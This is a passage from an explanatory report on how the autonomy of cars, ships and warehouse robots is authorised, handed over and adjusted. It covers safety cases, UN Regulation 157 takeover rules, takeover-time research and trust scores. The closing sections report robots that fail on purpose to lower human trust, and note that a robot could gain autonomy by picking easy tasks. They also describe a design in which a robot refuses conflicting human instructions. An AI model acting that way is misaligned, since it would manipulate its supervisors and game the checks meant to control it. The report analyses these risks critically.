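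While the system is driving, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding. If the vehicle asks her to take over, the immunity ends after the time allowed by the authorisation. An injured person can claim from the vehicle's insurer under an earlier law, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

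The Act also lets the government suspend or withdraw an authorisation and fine regulated companies. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false safety information or withholds safety information that matters. Signing a safety case therefore has legal consequences, because leaving out bad results can be an offence.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the full scheme still needs detailed regulations. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) lists type approval, authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring among the areas where the United Kingdom still had to develop rules and procedures in July 2026. The government's published target for full implementation is the second half of 2027. Until then, the division of responsibility is set out in law but not yet put into practice, and no court has tested it on a disputed handover.

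### Choosing the signatory

Four kinds of signatory could approve a promotion, and each has knowledge or power that the others lack.

| Signatory | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company executive | Controls the budget, the schedule and access to evidence | Gains from an early launch |
| Independent assessor | Did not build the system and can question its design | Cannot stop the fleet, and often depends on the applicant for payment |
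| Government authority | Can refuse or withdraw permission | Knows less about the system than its developers do |
| Site operator | Knows the place and can stop work there | Cannot inspect the software |

Consumer Reports argues that without independent evaluation, the decision whether a system is safe enough "rests solely with the manufacturer". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that a review of a company's internal processes depends on the reviewer's judgment, and that outside testers may lack the capacity to assess these systems across complex situations.

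A second reviewer may catch something the first overlooked, though the alliance is right that this does not make the judgment objective. Before the Tempe crash, an outsider without Uber's engineering skills could have asked what protected a pedestrian during the software's one-second braking delay. The worry about capacity is more serious and will grow as developers adopt systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider such systems, citing their limited transparency and the difficulty of tracing the cause of an accident.

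Each signatory should sign only for what they can check and control. In the taxi example, the executive signs that the safety case is complete and that the company will act on its indicators. The assessor signs that the evidence supports the claims, and the authority grants permission. The local manager signs that the streets match the ODD and that enough staff are on duty to reach a stopped car. For the hospital robot, the manufacturer should answer for the software, because the hospital can judge its corridors but not the code.

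### What the sign-off should record

A signature under the words "approved for driverless operation" would be almost useless a year later. The taxi company's record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Remove the safety driver from 20 cars |
| Version | Software 8.2 with the current sensors |
| Domain | The district's mapped streets, in daylight, without snow, up to 30 mph |
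| Evidence | The fifth edition of the safety case, with the assumptions that nobody has tested |
| Dissent | An engineer's objection that the tests included too few wheelchair users, and the company's answer |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if the company retrains the software or an indicator crosses its threshold |
| Named person | The head of safety, who can ground the fleet |

Naming the software version and domain in the permission prevents a later manager from extending it to new software or a new district. The permission also needs to identify who is responsible for parts that another company supplies. According to a British paper on approving a driving system separately from the car, legal responsibility could become unclear between the supplier and the vehicle maker.

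Recording dissent gives the signatory a reason to look at the weakest part of the case. If a taxi later hits a wheelchair user, investigators can also see whether the company knew of the gap and what it did about it. Some engineers will hesitate to put an objection in writing, so the company has to make sure that objecting doesn't harm their careers.

If a permission has an expiry date, the drivers return to the cars unless someone renews it, so a permission based on old evidence doesn't continue just because everyone was too busy to end it.

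### Can anyone trust the signature?

Removing safety drivers saves money immediately, which puts pressure on whoever signs. A company with 200 cars that pays each driver $30 an hour for 16 hours a day would save $96,000 a day, so another month of testing would cost almost $3 million. Governments feel pressure too. Sidley notes that the US Department of Transportation has described its recent work on automated driving as part of "a race with China to out-innovate".

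A company can reduce this pressure by fixing the criteria before the trial begins, when nobody knows which result they will favour. It can also give the authority the indicator data directly and agree in advance at which readings the drivers will return. An executive who wanted to keep the cars driverless after such a reading would then have to break a published commitment, which is harder than interpreting the data optimistically.

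Payment creates a different conflict of interest, because an assessor who depends on car makers for work may hesitate to fail one. Where authorities accept each other's approvals, a manufacturer can also look for the most lenient authority. Even a formally independent assessor can be careless. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that an outside company hired as independent adviser had endorsed the safety case without checking it properly. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

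The remedy is to stop applicants from choosing the assessors they pay. Applicants could pay into a common fund, and the authority could appoint the assessor and receive the report directly, even if it is unfavourable. The European Commission's October proposals also include harmonised audits of safety management systems, which would give applicants less reason to look for a lenient authority. These changes would have fixed the Nimrod safety case only if the assessor had looked for mistakes. An authority should therefore ask assessors what they tried to disprove, as well as what they concluded.

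A signature can also push blame onto someone with little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had failed to watch the road, but she had not chosen to work alone, to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking or to delay the software's response.

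An operator can be blamed without having signed anything, so removing the signatures would not solve this problem. It would be better to require signatures from the people who made those choices, and to let nobody sign for a risk they cannot refuse or reduce. If a hospital asks a porter to sign each morning that the delivery robot is safe, it is asking her to vouch for software she has never seen. She can fairly sign that she is on the ward, knows how to stop the robot and is free to respond.

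## What does a human acknowledgment achieve when control changes hands?

A porter who signs on at the start of a shift agrees to respond when the delivery robot needs help, but she may be on the phone or in another room when it does. An acknowledgment lets the robot confirm that someone has answered this particular request. It is harder to establish whether she can control the robot safely, and how much of this the robot can check depends on the design of the handover.

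### The steps of a handover

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway in conditional autonomy, and there are roadworks ahead that it cannot handle.

| Step | What happens | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | The car recognises that it is approaching a limit | The driver gets no request |
| 2. Request | It signals the driver to take over and starts a timer | The driver carries on reading |
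| 3. Show | It displays the hazard and the time left | She takes over without knowing why |
| 4. Acknowledge | She responds | The timer runs out and the fallback starts |
| 5. Check | The car checks that she is holding the wheel and looking at the road | The car keeps control and repeats the request |
| 6. Transfer | The car stops steering and she starts | Both steer, or neither does |
| 7. Confirm | A light and a sound tell her that she is driving | She may think the car is still driving |

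The car keeps control until step 6, so a driver who has acknowledged the request but not yet gripped the wheel is not driving. The timer has to start at the request, because the hazard gets closer whether or not she has noticed. It also has to end early enough for the fallback to work. If the car needs eight seconds to stop, it has to start braking early enough to stop before the roadworks.

An acknowledgment should also apply to only one request. If a second hazard appears while the driver is reaching for the wheel, her response to the first request doesn't show that she has noticed the new hazard. In a remote handover, the connection can also drop between the transfer and the confirmation, so a remotely operated vessel should control itself until it receives live commands and return to its fallback if they stop.

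### Why a safety stop must not wait

A driver who wants to switch on the automation is already driving, so if the car waits for her to confirm, she drives for a few seconds longer. A transition to a higher level of autonomy can therefore always wait for an acknowledgment.

A safety stop can't wait for the driver's approval, because at 108 km/h every second brings the car 30 metres closer to the hazard. A stop that needed approval would also fail when it was needed most, for instance if the driver had fainted. The driver should be able to cancel a mistaken stop by taking control, but the car must still stop if the driver doesn't respond. Once it has stopped, the automation can stay off until the driver deliberately switches it back on. Factories apply the same principle when they require someone to reset a machine by hand before it restarts.

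### What a button press can show

A driver who presses a button to acknowledge a request to take over might be showing that she noticed the request, understands the situation, accepts control, or accepts responsibility for what happens next. She may also have pressed it just to silence the alert. Designs differ in which of these they can verify.

| Design | Noticed the request | Understands the situation | Accepts control | Accepts responsibility |
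|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button for all alerts | Probably | No | No | No |
| Separate "take control" button | Probably | No | Yes, if she pressed it deliberately | No |
| Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road | Yes | No, but she has had a chance to look | Yes | No |
| Question about the hazard, such as which side it is on | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Signed duty at the start of a shift | No | No | No | Yes, for the duties it names |

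Understanding is the hardest to verify, because a camera shows only where the driver is looking. A question about the hazard is a better test, but answering it takes time, so it is more suitable for a ship's operator with several minutes to respond than for a driver with seven seconds.

Responsibility depends on the law and on what the person agreed to beforehand, so pressing a button cannot settle it. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, for example, a user-in-charge who misses the deadline for taking over could become responsible for the driving without touching anything, while the car is still steering itself to a stop.

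### UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for such a handover. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It entered into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally limited the automation to 60 km/h, but the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. A later amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), mainly concerns lane changes.

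The driver can switch the system on only if she is in her seat with her belt fastened, the road and weather are suitable, and the car has detected no relevant fault. The car must then keep checking that she could take over. It needs at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. Without them it warns her, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds it must issue a *transition demand*, the Regulation's name for a takeover request. It must also issue one if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unfastens her belt.

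A driver who falls asleep just after giving those signs could go unnoticed for 30 seconds. Another 15 seconds of warnings and at least 10 seconds of takeover request may follow before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it would cover about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. The delay is not dangerous on its own, because the car is still driving itself, but if a hazard appears early in that period, the driver who is meant to be the backup will be asleep.

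Once the car issues a transition demand, it has to follow this timetable:

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and turns off any film or game on its own screens |
| By 4 seconds | Escalates the warning and adds one the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a *minimum-risk manoeuvre* if she has not taken over |
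| End of the manoeuvre | Stands still with its hazard lights on, and keeps the automation off until someone restarts the engine |

The minimum-risk manoeuvre is the system's fallback. The car brakes gently, at no more than about 4 m/s², and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately.

The driver has no button that merely silences the request, which ends only when she takes over or the manoeuvre begins. To take over, she has to do one of the following:

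- steer while holding the wheel, firmly enough to rule out an accidental touch
- brake or accelerate while holding the wheel
- use the off switch, which must resist accidental presses, while in control of the steering
- take hold of the wheel after a request, if the car confirms that she is attentive

For that last option, the car may accept any one of these signs: she is looking mainly at the road ahead, she is looking at the mirrors, or her head movements are mainly directed at driving. This check verifies that she has noticed the request and accepts control, but not that she understands the situation, since a driver who has looked up for half a second may pass. The Regulation leaves her legal duties to other rules.

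Every car must also record each request, its cause and how the automation ended, but it need not record where the driver was looking. Timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, so the recorded gap between a request and a takeover could be wrong by up to two seconds. That is a large error for an investigator judging whether a driver had enough time.

### How long people take to respond

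*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a request or critical event to the driver's first intervention, such as steering, braking or pressing a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

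Comparisons within the experiments suggest what makes a driver slower or faster:

| Difference | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time in the experiment | 1.00 second faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

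The last figure comes from five or fewer experiments. The effect of practice matters for safety because a driver whose car rarely needs help will have had little practice when she has to take over.

Average response times also don't show how long the slowest people take. For *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive a simulator in which nothing urgent happened. People responded more slowly, and their times varied more, when they had been reading a newspaper than when they had been watching the automation. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice to design for this range instead of the average.

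A driver who takes 25 seconds when nothing is urgent might be much faster in an emergency. The meta-analysis also found that people with more time tend to use it, so these experiments measure willingness as well as ability. But ten seconds after a request, the car can't easily distinguish a driver who is reading to the end of a paragraph from one who is too confused to act.

Most of the evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, describes 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. Much of that speed is probably due to test drivers already watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would take control.

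The review also includes older drivers who had been reading and faced no urgent danger. They took 4.33 seconds on average to begin responding, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 8% of them would have needed more than 7 seconds, the total time researchers often give distracted drivers.

### How well they drive afterwards

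A driver can respond quickly and still drive badly. The meta-analysis measured takeover time, not takeover quality, as Martens and Zhang caution in their 2020 presentation of it, *Transition from automated to manual driving*. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time tend to respond sooner but drive worse, often because they overreact. In one experiment, drivers responded after an average of 2.1 seconds when they had 5 seconds and 2.9 seconds when they had 7. Even with 7 seconds, they were poorly aware of their surroundings.

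Liang and colleagues therefore recommend adding a buffer to the time the driver needs to respond:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The estimated buffer is the time budget an experiment supported minus the typical takeover time. Across ten experiments, the buffer averaged 6 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds, for a total of nearly 9 seconds. In eight of the ten, however, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the researchers could not have found out whether more time would have helped. The 6-second buffer may therefore be too short.

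If a request comes very early, drivers may see nothing wrong, treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that cars could adapt the time budget to the driver and the traffic, but the car would then have to predict the driver's takeover time. Underestimating a drowsy driver's takeover time by two seconds would use up a third of the average buffer.

Researchers also disagree on what a good takeover is. The review lists 38 measures, and some of them conflict. Braking hard keeps the car far from the obstacle, which counts as a success on one measure, but it may also alarm passengers or cause the car behind to crash into it. Until there is a common standard, a manufacturer can choose the measure that makes its handover look best.

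### A request that comes too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when it detects a barrier across its lane 180 metres ahead. At that speed, it will hit the barrier in six seconds. The driver is holding a phone and needs eight seconds before she can drive safely.

The car would reach the barrier four seconds before the earliest time for a minimum-risk manoeuvre, so it has to calculate its own deadline. To stop from 30 metres per second at 4 m/s², it needs 30² / (2 × 4) = 112.5 metres. It can travel 67.5 metres before it has to brake, which gives the driver only 2.25 seconds to respond. Leaving a small margin, it starts to brake after 2 seconds, without an acknowledgment from the driver.

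| Seconds after the request | If the car waits for the driver | If the car brakes by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 m left, 108 km/h | 180 m left, 108 km/h |
| 2 | 120 m left, 108 km/h | 120 m left, starts to brake |
| 4 | 60 m left, 108 km/h | 68 m left, 79 km/h |
| 6 | Hits the barrier at 108 km/h | 32 m left, 50 km/h |
| 8 | | 12 m left, 22 km/h, and the driver is ready |
| 9.5 | | Stopped 7.5 m from the barrier |

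Under the Regulation, the system has to keep driving during the takeover request. It should not normally stop the car in that time, but it may stop for an obstacle. It must give an unresponsive driver at least ten seconds to take over, and must still brake when necessary while it waits.

Now suppose the driver presses a button by reflex after 1.5 seconds, and the car treats this as a takeover. Even if she recovers unusually quickly and starts braking as hard as she can at 4.5 seconds, slowing at 8 m/s², she will hit the barrier at about 48 km/h. The acknowledgment made the outcome worse because it switched off a system that would have stopped the car in time. The Regulation reduces this danger by requiring emergency braking to stay available after the driver takes over.

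Once the car has stopped in the motorway lane, it has to switch on its hazard lights, keep signalling to the driver and stay where it is until she drives off. A car that can change lanes could use the hard shoulder, but only if it had enough time to find a gap.

More warning would be the better solution. The full ten seconds at a steady 108 km/h, followed by a gentle stop, would take about 410 metres. The Regulation requires that much notice for events the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, but not for unexpected obstacles. A car approved for 130 km/h may have sensors that detect obstacles only up to 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds. It can stop within that distance by braking at 5 m/s², but few distracted drivers could take over safely in that time. The car therefore has to protect itself from a sudden obstacle, and the driver's acknowledgment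 is of little use.

### Handovers at sea

The operator of an autonomous ship may be in a control centre on land and may have to cross the room before taking over. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial on highly automated inland vessels that suggests takeovers can take more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. In a survey about conventional merchant ships, respondents estimated that it takes on the order of minutes to respond and work out what is happening. These estimates are weaker evidence than measured times, but they suggest that a ship may have to operate safely without human help for much longer than a car.

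Christensen and colleagues tested a full handover on a small autonomous vessel in a harbour. They ran the same scenario five times, with a flag on a buoy to indicate that divers were in the water. In each run:

1. A researcher raised the alert by hand.
2. An AI model that interprets images chose a short path from options drawn on the camera view.
3. The vessel started to follow that path, while the operator on land saw a map and a brief explanation.
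4. The operator took over with a joystick, which had priority over the automation at all times, and stopped the vessel safely at the dock.

The trial shows that people can override a real vessel in the middle of a fallback manoeuvre, but five runs are too few to establish how reliably they would do so. Even with no failures in those runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 45%, at 95% confidence. The operators were also taking part in an experiment, so they were probably expecting something to happen. The trial did not test whether the vessel would have detected the flag by itself.

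The AI model took about 30 seconds to choose a path. At 5 knots, a vessel would travel 77 metres in that time. The vessel therefore needs a simpler fallback that works without the model, such as holding its position.

Holding position isn't always right either. In a separate test with 40 harbour scenes, people judged it acceptable in 45%, compared with 68% for the path chosen by the best version of the model. The margins of error overlap, so the model's advantage is uncertain. But a vessel beside a fire is clearly in a bad place to wait for its operator.

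### Mode confusion

*Mode confusion* is a mistaken belief about what the automation is currently doing. A driver who thinks the car is steering when it is not may let it drift off the road, and having acknowledged an earlier request will not prevent this.

A car that offers several kinds of automation makes this mistake easier. One system may let the driver look away, while another steers in much the same way but requires her to supervise. Under the UN rules for such assistance systems, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible. If automated lane keeping switched itself off and an assistance system took over, the wheel would keep turning and she might not notice that her duty had changed. Regulation 157 forbids this automatic switch, so the driver has to steer and control the speed when the automation ends.

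The status light must sit near the driver's line of sight, change when she receives a takeover request and go out when she takes over. Even with this light, if she presses the brake without holding the wheel, she may slow the car and believe she is driving. The automation is still on, however. It responds with a takeover request and does not give her control of the steering until she takes the wheel.

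The operators in the harbour trial wanted a constant display of who had control and a clear announcement when it changed. They had to divide their attention between the map and the camera, and asked for the hazard and the vessel's path to appear on the camera picture. These comments from five sessions are useful for designing a better display, but they are too few to show that it would prevent mistakes.

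Displaying who is in control matters even more when functions are handed over separately. If a ship's operator takes over the steering but not the engines, a light that reads "manual" is misleading. The display should list each function and who controls it, and the operator should confirm the one she is taking over.

### Pressing the button by reflex

People who receive many alerts can learn to acknowledge them without thinking. Suppose an operator receives 40 alerts in a shift, and one alert in 400 requires her to take over. If she accepts every alert within two seconds without looking, she will make a serious mistake about once every ten shifts, even though her logged response times will be excellent.

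Response time is a poor measure of understanding even without frequent alerts. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready barely varied between situations. Putting hands on the wheel may be largely a reflex, while deciding what to do takes longer in complicated traffic. They therefore count a takeover only from the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. This is a better test than a button press, although a startled driver can also jerk the wheel.

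Some mariners share the worry about habit. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 people, including captains, watch officers and students, about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Some respondents feared that officers would rely on it too much, and one wrote that the officer on watch "would stop thinking by himself". The survey measured opinions about still images and did not test whether anyone accepted a bad recommendation.

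The most useful remedy is to send fewer alerts. A notice that the battery has fallen to 60% needs neither the same sound as a takeover request nor an acknowledgment. For the requests that remain, the button that silences the alarm should not also accept control. If there is enough time, the operator could mark the hazard on the camera image before the transfer, which requires her to look for it. She would soon answer a fixed question out of habit, so the correct answer has to depend on the scene. The fallback must keep running while she answers.

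### Several requests at once

An operator who supervises several machines may be busy when one of them needs her. Suppose she is responsible for four small ferries, and each needs her for five minutes every two hours. For any one ferry, the other three occupy her for 15 minutes of every two hours, so about one in eight of its requests will arrive while she is controlling another ferry.

That calculation assumes that the requests are independent. Fog or a failed radio mast could make all four ferries request help at once. If each then needs five minutes, the last one waits 15 minutes before the operator can look at it. An operator who was quick enough for one ferry is then far too slow, even though she is working at the same speed.

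Christensen and colleagues cite a controlled study by Veitch and others in which operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. How well they took over also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond, and they did worse without decision support. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one person could supervise several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions.

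A control centre should rank requests by how soon each ferry's fallback will stop being safe, not by which alarm came first. Each acknowledgment has to name one ferry, and an "acknowledge all" button should only silence the alarm sound. While an operator is controlling one ferry, the system should send other requests to a colleague. If nobody is free, each ferry has to stay safe by itself for as long as it might have to wait. A ferry that can hold its position for only five minutes needs an operator who will be free within five minutes, so the number of ferries each operator supervises has to be low enough to make that possible.

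## Can a trust score decide the level while the robot is working?

A robot may need more help as a shift goes on, for instance when its scanner gets dirty or the aisle fills with people. Software could adjust the robot's autonomy level using a *trust score*, a number it updates as the robot works. The software could only switch between levels the robot already has permission to use, because a lasting promotion needs a sign-off. Some published scores estimate how reliable the robot is, while others estimate how much a person trusts it.

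### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the machine. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the belief that a person or machine will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could be harmed. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) uses "trustworthiness" to mean a system's real competence, given its authority and the consequences of its actions. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) describes trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. When it doesn't match, people make one of two errors, which Lee and See call misuse and disuse.

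| | Reliable robot | Unreliable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts it | Appropriate reliance | Misuse |
| Person distrusts it | Disuse | Appropriate caution |

If human trust set the autonomy level, an unreliable robot with a trusting supervisor would get more freedom, which is the most dangerous of the four cases. The mistake would also reinforce itself. After a few uneventful weeks, the supervisor checks and intervenes less, so her estimated trust rises. The robot then gets more autonomy, which gives her even less reason to watch it, although nobody has learned anything new about the robot.

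Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot's reliability. In Xu's *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), 21 robotics researchers supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads, forest paths and coastlines. Their reported trust depended strongly on who they were and how often they had taken control, but only weakly on how often the drone's software had failed. When they repeated the same routes, they intervened about as often as before but reported different levels of trust. Hobbs and colleagues write that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after an error. A person with a very heavy workload may rely on a system she doesn't trust.

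### A reliability score, step by step

A reliability score can start from a count of successes and failures. Suppose a pallet truck is permitted to use conditional autonomy, and its software scores each aisle crossing. A crossing succeeds if the truck completes it without help, and fails if the truck gets stuck or stops needlessly.

The score uses a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape. If both start at 1, the curve is flat, so every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. Each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b. The average of the curve is

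mean = a / (a + b).

After 98 successes and 2 failures, a is 99 and b is 3, so the mean is 99/102, or 0.971. A truck with 32 successes and no failures has the same mean, 33/34, although its record is about a third as long. The mean alone therefore doesn't show how much evidence there is.

Under the model, the true success rate has only a 5% chance of being below the *lower 5% bound*, which is 0.939 for the longer record and 0.913 for the shorter one. A cautious rule uses this bound so that a truck can't gain autonomy from a short lucky run.

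With a single threshold, a truck would switch back and forth between levels, and its operator would keep gaining and losing the duty to watch. If the threshold were 0.94, the first truck would need only two more successes to pass it, and one failure would then take it back below. The solution is to set a higher threshold for moving up a level than for moving down. Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and a household thermostat uses it to avoid switching the heating on and off every minute.

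Suppose conditional autonomy becomes available when the lower bound reaches 0.95, and the truck returns to supervised operation when the bound falls below 0.93:

| Record so far | Mean | Lower 5% bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 successes, 2 failures | 0.971 | 0.939 | Stays supervised |
| 121 successes, 2 failures | 0.976 | 0.950 | Conditional autonomy becomes available |
| 121 successes, 3 failures | 0.968 | 0.939 | Stays in conditional autonomy |
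| 121 successes, 4 failures | 0.961 | 0.929 | Returns to supervised operation |
| 176 successes, 4 failures | 0.973 | 0.950 | Conditional autonomy becomes available again |

The first and third rows have the same bound but different levels, because the truck keeps its current level until the bound crosses the relevant threshold. One failure straight after the rise does not change the level, but two in a row send the truck back to supervision. It then needs 55 consecutive successes to qualify again.

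A long record makes the score slow to react. After 980 successes and 20 failures, the truck would have to fail about 40 times in a row before the bound fell below 0.93. The usual remedy is to give older crossings less weight, for example by multiplying the earlier counts by 0.99 at each crossing. The score is then based on the equivalent of about 100 crossings, and a truck with a perfect recent record drops after three consecutive failures.

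A score that reacts quickly by forgetting old crossings sooner can't also give strong evidence of reliability. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, the memory shrinks to about 50 crossings. Even a truck that never fails then can't get its lower bound above 0.943, so it would never reach the 0.95 threshold.

### Harder tasks and worse failures

These calculations treat every crossing as equally difficult. Suppose a truck fails once in 950 crossings of an empty aisle and ten times in 50 crossings among people. The lower bound is 0.982 for its combined record, but about 0.69 for the crossings among people alone.

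The same problem can cause a good truck to be demoted. If the warehouse starts sending it through the aisle at the busiest time of day, its score falls even though the truck hasn't changed. Once the truck is under supervision, a manager may give it easier jobs, which raises its score and returns it to the work it couldn't do. Separate scores for quiet and busy crossings would prevent this, but each would be based on less evidence.

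With a separate score, the truck also starts under supervision in a new situation, because the lower bound is 0.05 when there is no record. This works only if the software detects that the situation is new. If it classifies a wet floor as an ordinary one, the truck keeps the high score it earned on dry floors. Deliberate tests can fill some of the gaps in the record. Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to rehearse close manoeuvres in orbit, in which two satellites fly 50 km apart while their software behaves as if they were 1 km apart.

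Failures also differ in severity. One truck might stop needlessly twice in 100 crossings, while another completes 999 of 1,000 and drives into someone on the remaining one. The second truck has the higher mean score, 0.998 against 0.971, but any sensible manager would take it out of service.

Giving the collision more weight doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of weight then determines which truck scores higher. The second truck still beats the first, at 0.979, if the collision counts as 20 failures, but falls below it, to 0.908, if the collision counts as 100. The weighted score also no longer estimates how often crossings succeed, and the weight has no effect until somebody has been hit. By the 3/n formula, even 1,000 clean crossings can't rule out a collision rate of one in 350. Collisions and near misses therefore need their own rule, such as LEA-1's immediate suspension after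 a single near miss.

The most serious objection is that the score often depends on the sensors that are failing. Suppose a truck fails in 5% of crossings, but its dirty scanner misses half of those failures. After 1,000 crossings the log would contain about 25 failures, which gives a lower bound of 0.965 on the success rate. The true rate is 0.95, so even this cautious estimate is too high. After 10,000 crossings the bound would rise to about 0.972, because more data narrows the interval around the wrong rate. Another source, such as a ceiling camera or the people who work in the aisle, has to report some of the outcomes.

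### Methods that estimate human trust

Many published trust scores estimate the person's attitude. One of the best known is OPTIMo, which Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced in 2015. It treats trust as a hidden number between 0 and 1 and updates it in two steps, typically every three seconds. First, it predicts how the robot's latest performance will change the person's trust:

expected trust = previous trust + b + w × p + d × (p − previous p).

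Here p is 1 when the robot performs well and 0 when it fails. The other three numbers describe one person's habits, and the software learns them from her earlier sessions.

OPTIMo then corrects the prediction using the person's behaviour. A person is more likely to take control when her trust is low or has just dropped, so an intervention lowers the estimate. The model allows for interventions that have other causes, such as a change of route. It also uses her answers when the system asks whether she has gained or lost trust.

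For one participant, Xu found b = −0.0089, w = 0.0153 and d = 0.0029. Three seconds of good performance therefore raised his expected trust by 0.0064. The first three seconds of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds lowered it by 0.0089. When his trust was steady at 0.8, the model gave a 99.6% chance that he would intervene. The same formula gives a 9% chance at 0.85.

Xu trained the model on the first half of each participant's ten sessions and tested it on the second half. The average error was 0.16 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 0.12 for a version that updated about once per session. The predictions correlated significantly with reported trust for only a third of the participants, though five reports each were too few to detect many real correlations. For the participant above, the error was 0.09. He goes from almost certain to intervene to unlikely to intervene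 within 0.05 on the same scale, so the estimate is too rough to show when he is about to take over.

Xu used OPTIMo in a second system, which makes a robot slow down and steer more smoothly after its supervisor loses trust. This cautious behaviour starts when the trust estimate falls far enough below its highest value in the previous 15 seconds, and ends when the estimate rises far enough above its lowest value in the same window. Both thresholds are fitted to the individual supervisor. This is a reasonable use of human trust, because a mistaken estimate makes the robot slower without giving it any new authority.

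### Matching autonomy to trust

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, go further and tie a robot's autonomy directly to estimated human trust. Their method is for remote teams, where the robot can't see the person and has only the messages between them. It calculates how often each kind of message should occur:

rate = base rate × e^(θ₁S₁ + θ₂S₂ + …).

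Each S is a feature of the team, such as how often the person has contacted this robot before or how much she trusts it, and each θ is the strength of that feature's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that θ for trust is −2. A rise in trust from 0.2 to 0.7 would then multiply the rate of "What are you doing?" messages by e^(−1), or about 0.37. The software works backwards from the messages, using Bayes' rule:

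new probability of a trust level ∝ old probability × chance of the latest messages at that level.

A person who asks fewer questions appears more trusting, but she might be too busy to ask. The robot would then gain autonomy when nobody had time to check it.

Li and Zhang define the autonomy level as 1 − α, where α is the chance that the robot obeys an instruction that conflicts with its own judgment. A robot with an autonomy level of 0.9 would refuse nine out of ten such instructions. During stable periods, the level follows estimated trust. When trust is low, the robot tries to rebuild it, for instance by explaining its decision or apologising.

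Sixteen students tested the method in a simulated rescue game, each working with two robots to find earthquake victims before a gas leak caused an explosion. In the comparison condition, the robots' autonomy stayed at a fixed level based on the trust each student reported after practice. With the new method, the success rate rose to almost 100% and the students sent fewer commands. All 16 preferred it, although two wanted a manual override.

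The game favoured autonomous robots because only they could detect the gas. The experiment did not include a robot with a faulty gas sensor, which could have given the same confident explanation and won the same trust. The robots in the new condition also both adjusted their autonomy and tried to repair trust, so the improvement may have come largely from the explanations. Li and Zhang suggest a more cautious estimate of trust for safety-critical work, but even a cautious estimate of someone's trust in a robot is not evidence that the robot is safe.

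Robots can also change the trust that such a score measures. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that cleared a table with a human partner, in tests with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. The robot built trust by moving low-risk objects first, and sometimes failed on purpose to lower its partner's trust. Performance was not always best when trust was highest. If more trust brought more autonomy, a robot could gain autonomy by choosing easy tasks early, without getting better at the hard ones.

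### Tests with physical robots

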